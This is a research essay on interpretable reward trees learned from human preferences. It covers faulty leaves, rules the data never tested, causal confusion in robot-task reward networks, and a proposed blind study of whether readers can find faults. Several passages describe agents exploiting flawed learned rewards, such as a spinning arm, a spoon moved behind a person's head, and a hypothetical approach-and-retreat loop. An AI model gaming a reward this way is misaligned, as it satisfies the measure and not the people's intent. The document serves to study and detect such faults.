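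As this reading would suggest, the agents moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive but never fired. Kalra and Brown had found the fault in the trees before training these agents. Agents trained on the T-REX reward behaved the same way, which was the first sign of a problem in its network. The cause may be different, however, because nobody showed that T-REX also lowered the reward for the yellow flash.

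*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX and the preference datasets for both games. Its agents averaged 3,335.7 points on Beam Rider, about ten times the mean that Kalra and Brown obtained with T-REX. An agent that never fires could not score that much. This makes it less certain that a shared fault in the data explains the failure to fire, which may also depend on how Kalra and Brown trained their networks and agents.

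That paper also examines the networks using attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the predicted reward. It reports that the networks seemed to be learning relevant features. An attention map can show that a network responds to a certain part of the screen, but the map alone doesn't explain what that part represents to the network.

The readings of the Atari trees have a similar weakness. Two extreme states can differ in many ways at once, including the positions of the ships, the number of enemies and the colour of the screen, and most states lie between them. Kalra and Brown do not report a more direct test, which would add or remove a yellow flash in a frame, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the routing probabilities. If the flash alone moved a state from the leaf with reward 1 to the leaf with reward 0, the explanation would be much more secure.

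## Errors that a readable tree can hide

A small reward tree can give the wrong reward even when every rule in it is easy to read. A leaf may cover moments that have little in common, and a rule may be missing because nobody recorded the behaviour that would have produced it. In most of the published cases, the researchers found the faults because they already knew the right reward, which someone who needs a reward tree usually doesn't know.

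### One reward for unlike moments

A leaf's rule shows which steps belong in the leaf, but not how much their true rewards differ. Bewley and colleagues plotted their 17-leaf Chase tree's reward for every recorded step against the oracle's. The correlation was 0.903, and most leaves contained steps of similar true quality, but leaf 16 gave the same reward to steps with a wide spread of true rewards, including several very bad ones. They suggest that this leaf needed another split, perhaps at altitude 50.

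If altitude was the problem, the path to leaf 16 lacks an altitude test that appears elsewhere in the tree. An engineer who finds "altitude below 50" on one branch therefore still has to check the other branches.

A leaf's average reward barely reflects a rare disaster. Suppose 99 steps in a leaf have a true reward of −30 and one step below the altitude limit has −130. Even a perfect average is −31, and an agent receives that reward whether or not it flies too low within that leaf. The zero-one criterion may not separate the bad step either. With 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, each flight appears in ten on average. Isolating one flight's bad step mainly affects those ten comparisons, and helps only if the tree predicted some of them wrongly.

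Leaf 13 had the opposite problem. Its reward came from a single step of a very good flight, when the other jet was more than 73 units away, so a poor position got credit for the whole flight. Bewley and colleagues could trace the error to its exact source, which is a real advantage of the tree, but they noticed it because they had the oracle's rewards for comparison.

Without an oracle, a user can print the number of steps and the variance next to each leaf. The count shows the problem with leaf 13, but the variance doesn't because it is zero there. The variance can also miss a mixture like the one in leaf 16. Every step of a flight gets the same score, so if three flights with equal per-step scores pass through a leaf, its variance is zero even if one of them nearly hit the ground there.

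A minimum leaf size would have prevented leaf 13, but if it were too high, it would also remove leaves for rare dangers, such as flying too low in the Chase task. One could also ask a person whether the most dissimilar moments in a leaf deserve the same reward.

### Rules that the data could not produce

A tree may have no rule about altitude because the labeller doesn't care about it, or because the data never tested it. In an invented example, three flights each keep a constant altitude and a constant distance from another aircraft for ten steps. The labeller wants the flight to be close to the other aircraft but never below altitude 50.

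| Flight | Altitude | Distance | Labeller's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | Best |
| B | 75 | 40 | Middle |
| C | 90 | 60 | Worst |

The algorithm tries altitude thresholds of 67.5 and 82.5, but not 50. Adding 50 by hand would not change any returns, because every step would fall on the same side of it. A labeller with no altitude limit would give the same three labels, so the algorithm would build the same tree. More labels can't help, because the labeller has already compared every pair.

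Adding flight D, at altitude 40 and distance 20, makes the right threshold available, because the midpoint between 40 and 60 is 50. The labeller ranks D last. With evenly spaced scores, a first split at 50 corrects three of the six comparisons, more than any other first split.

The CartPole tree lacked a boundary for the cart's position for the same reason. The Chase tree has a less obvious gap. It has no distance threshold below 43.3, so its distance tests treat 0, 20 and 43 alike, although the oracle subtracts 20 points at 0, nothing at the ideal distance of 20, and 23 points at 43. A reader without the oracle's formula might conclude that the labeller didn't mind how close the jets came.

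Missing data can also produce a rule that rewards the wrong behaviour. With only flights A, B and C, the algorithm may split at altitude 67.5 and give the lower side a higher reward, because the best flight happened to be the lowest. That leaf has no lower bound, so an aircraft at altitude 10 gets the same reward as flight A, although the labeller would consider it far too low.

A tree may lack a rule about a feature because the labeller does not care about it or because the relevant comparisons are missing. To find out which, an engineer can list each feature's recorded range beside the tree and, for each known requirement, count the comparisons between a trajectory that meets it and one that breaks it. If there are none, the missing rule is not evidence of what the labeller wants, and the engineer can simulate the missing behaviour and ask the labeller about it.

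### Features that can stand in for each other

The tests "altitude below 67.5" and "distance below 30" both separate flight A from flights B and C. They produce the same leaf rewards, returns and loss, so the labels give no reason to choose one over the other. Testing the tree on new flights doesn't help if altitude and distance rise together in those flights too. Either rule might also look sensible to a pilot.

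The 30 aircraft features include many such substitutes, among them straight-line and horizontal distance, and several angles that compare the directions in which the two jets point. In the Land task, the reference jet marks a landing position at altitude zero, so the aircraft's altitude equals its difference in altitude from the reference jet. A tree could use either, and the choice would matter only if the runway were moved to a different height.

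The most detailed study of this problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), used neural networks. It covered three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The researchers produced trajectories of varying quality by adding random actions to a skilled policy, and an oracle labelled them by the true reward. In the main experiment, they trained each network on 52,326 comparisons and measured its accuracy on 1,770 comparisons from 60 separate trajectories. They also trained agents on the learned and true rewards, with three runs of each.

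| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These failures came from the learned rewards rather than the agents. On the reaching task, the agent trained on the network's reward earned an average return of 45.0 under that reward, while the agent trained on the true reward earned only 3.4. The true reward ranked the two agents in the opposite order. The agent trained on the network's reward folded its arm and spun very fast, and high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.

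In the feeding task, the network rewarded reducing the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of the distance between them. Nearly all the recorded movements approached from the front, where reducing one also reduces the other. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the learned reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon behind the person's head. A tree with the single test "signed difference below 0.05" would also reward a spoon behind the head. A careful reader could notice that the test has no lower limit, but would have to imagine the spoon there to see why that matters.

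Removing irrelevant features greatly improved the reaching agent. It didn't help with feeding, because the confusing feature there was a relevant one used in the wrong way. Checking that a tree tests only relevant features can therefore miss errors.

Leaving out a relevant feature can be just as harmful. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent with the true reward and the same limited view still succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward, not for doing the task. A reward tree without a food feature could have the same fault, even if its rule about the spoon's position were clear.

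Accuracy on the labels did not reliably predict the agent's behaviour. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. With certain kinds of noise in the labels, the learned reward was closer to the true one on the training data but further from it in the states the agent later visited. This also limits what the Chase plot can establish, because Bewley and colleagues drew it from the same flights the tree had learned from.

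It is unclear how far these results carry over to trees, and nobody seems to have trained reward trees on the three robot tasks. The main text of the published study also gives less support for small models than Bewley and colleagues suggest when they cite it, stating only that larger reward models do not necessarily produce better agents.

More recent work tries to supply the missing information. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a small benchmark with misleading correlations. It reduces the confusion by choosing questions according to the model's uncertainty and by using the transitivity of preferences (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C). *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* instead asks people for a written reason with each choice and trains the model to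 rely on the features named in that reason. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* addresses the same problem in language models and sets out the causal assumptions that reward models need to generalise reliably.

Asking labellers to write reasons for their preferences could suit reward trees, because a tree's tests already name features. If a labeller writes "too far away", the algorithm could choose distance over altitude when both fit equally well. No published reward tree seems to do this. A simpler precaution is to print the alternatives that fit nearly as well beside each chosen split. A reader who sees both "distance below 30" and "altitude below 67.5" can then work out which flight would pass one test and fail the other.

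### When one label changes the tree

When two splits fit almost equally well, a single label can determine which one the tree uses. For example, suppose flight E, at altitude 60 and distance 60, is added to flights A, B and C and compared only with B. The correct answer is B because the labeller wants the aircraft to be close. The table shows the tree's first split under each answer, using the least-squares scores of the 2021 method.

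| Answer | Best first split | Comparisons it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| B is better (correct) | Distance below 50 | 3 of 4 |
| E is better (mistake) | Altitude below 67.5 | 3 of 4 |

Both split criteria give this result. One mistaken answer changes the first split from distance to altitude, and the rest of the tree can change too because every later split depends on the first. A reader who sees only the finished tree cannot tell how close that choice was.

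Bewley and Lecue report that their final method was much less sensitive to small changes in the data than the alternatives they tried, but they give no measurements. In the aircraft tasks, the rules stabilised during each run, and the number of leaves changed in a similar way in all ten repeats. But two trees with 17 leaves each can test entirely different features. Bewley and colleagues analysed only the best Chase tree, so it is unknown how many of the other nine also learned the altitude limit of 50.

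An engineer could measure stability by growing perhaps 100 trees on random resamples of the comparisons and counting how often each rule appears. The engineer would also need to compare the rewards these trees give to a common set of trajectories, because different rules can produce nearly the same reward. Resampling can't reveal a gap in the whole dataset. If no flight goes below 50, none of the 100 trees will have a rule for that range.

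### What an agent does with the rewards

An agent maximises its total reward over time, so it may not seek the leaf with the highest reward. If it can spend only one step in a leaf worth 1 but all 20 steps in a leaf worth 0.6, the second gives it 12 times as much. In a related problem, some agents in FoodLava collected the highest reward while stopping just outside the food. Reading the rewards also helps less if an agent trains on a soft tree and people read only the hardened version.

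The Chase tree contains features that the oracle doesn't use. One of its tests penalises a positive closing speed, which means the jets are moving apart. Bewley and colleagues call the extra features a sign of causal confusion, but note they may be harmless. Penalising separation could guide the agent towards the other jet before it gets close enough to earn a higher reward for distance. That would fit the tree's slightly negative regret.

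A small change to such a rule could make it exploitable. Suppose a leaf gives a reward of 1 whenever the closing speed is below −1, and every other leaf gives 0. An aircraft can approach at speed 2 for 15 steps, retreat at speed 6 for 5 steps, and end where it started with a return of 15. Flying steadily at the ideal distance earns nothing. A reward equal to the change in distance would not have this flaw, because the gains and losses would cancel over the loop.

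Whether an agent finds such a loophole depends on how thoroughly it searches. The aircraft agents considered only 200 action sequences before each move, and their Chase episodes were short. An agent with a stronger planner or longer episodes might find a loophole that these agents missed. Tien and colleagues tried penalising agents for departing from the training data, but performance got even worse.

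In the reaching task, a slight reward for speed became a large one because the arm could spin so fast. A tree with constant leaves can't reward speed without limit, because its reward for a step can never exceed that of its best leaf. But the agent can still keep collecting reward by staying in the wrong leaf for a long time.

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* notes that agents can learn to run to the right instead of going for the coin. Reading the reward function wouldn't reveal this fault, because it lies in what the agent learned from the reward. An engineer therefore has to watch an agent as well as read the tree. They could usefully have a planner generate the trajectory that spends the most time in each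 leaf, which for the Chase tree would give 17 short clips to review.

### Who did the reading

The researchers who built the reward trees also produced all the published interpretations of them. The participants in Bewley and Lecue's survey supplied labels but did not have to interpret the resulting tree. The RoboCar tree was interpreted after its agents had failed, and Kalra and Brown did not interpret the CartPole tree blind. Public reviews might have tested the interpretation of the Chase tree in Bewley and colleagues' 2022 paper, but there seem to be none.

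In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) compared how well people understood rewards of varying complexity when given different types of explanation. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found the task more demanding. Giving them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information increased their workload. Abstractions, which are simplified summaries of the reward, were the next most effective and reduced workload when the reward was complex.

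These findings are partly encouraging for reward trees, since a tree shows the reward directly. But it shows the whole reward, so a 17-leaf tree with several features may take a lot of effort to understand. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports a similar trade-off across a series of experiments and adds that abstractions have to suit the task and the user. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) studies the trade-off with a method from information theory that compresses information while keeping its most relevant parts.

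Sanneman's thesis also examines what it means for a person's idea of a reward to match an agent's. A statistical analysis of four measures found two separate components, one for whether the features and weights match and one for whether the resulting behaviour matches. Someone could therefore understand every rule in a tree and still predict the agent's behaviour badly.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* offers some evidence that seeing an agent's predicted rewards is not enough for people to understand the agent. In its experiment, 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars that divided the agent's predicted reward into types, some saw maps of what it focused on, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

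*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a user study of decision trees as explanations, rather than as rewards, for people working with an artificial agent. It compares the trees with other explanations and highlights the benefits of counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the result. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) applies that idea to neural-network rewards. It shows people two trajectories with different rewards so that they can work out what made the difference and perhaps notice a misalignment.

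*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people who can see the gaps in a robot's reward should be able to teach it more efficiently. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tested this with a real robot arm that had learned an incomplete reward. Participants gave the arm corrective demonstrations after different kinds of request, and in one kind the arm first performed the task under its current reward. The researchers told participants all four objectives in advance, such as keeping a mug upright and away from a laptop, and repeated them before each condition. The study measured how much the demonstrations improved the reward, not whether people could find an unknown fault by reading the reward.

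### How a blind test could work

No published study seems to have tested whether people can find faults in a reward tree without being told what to look for. Such a test would need both faulty and sound trees. A simple way to make them in CartPole would be to train one tree on trajectories that start at the centre of the track and another on trajectories that start near its edges. The second tree should have a boundary for the cart's position that the first lacks. Training agents from both starting points would confirm which trees were faulty.

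Readers would get a plain-language description of the task, but no reward formula. They would not know how many trees were faulty or how the experimenter had collected the data. For each tree, they would say whether it had a fault, where the fault was, and what an agent would do as a result. The test should include several tasks, or readers would soon learn to look for the missing boundary. Some of the sound trees should contain odd but harmless rules, like the one about closing speed.

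False alarms matter as much as missed faults. A reader who flags 8 of 10 faulty trees and 7 of 10 sound ones finds more faults than a reader who flags 6 of the faulty trees and 1 of the sound ones, but the second reader is much better at telling faulty trees from sound ones.

The experiment would also need comparison groups. One could see a neural-network reward with counterfactual trajectories, another could watch videos of trained agents without seeing any reward, and a third could read the same trees with leaf counts, feature ranges and competing splits added. If the video group found just as many faults, the main benefit of reading the tree would be that no agent has to be trained. The tree would have a clearer advantage if its readers could find silent misalignments, where the reward is wrong but the agent in the video behaves well.
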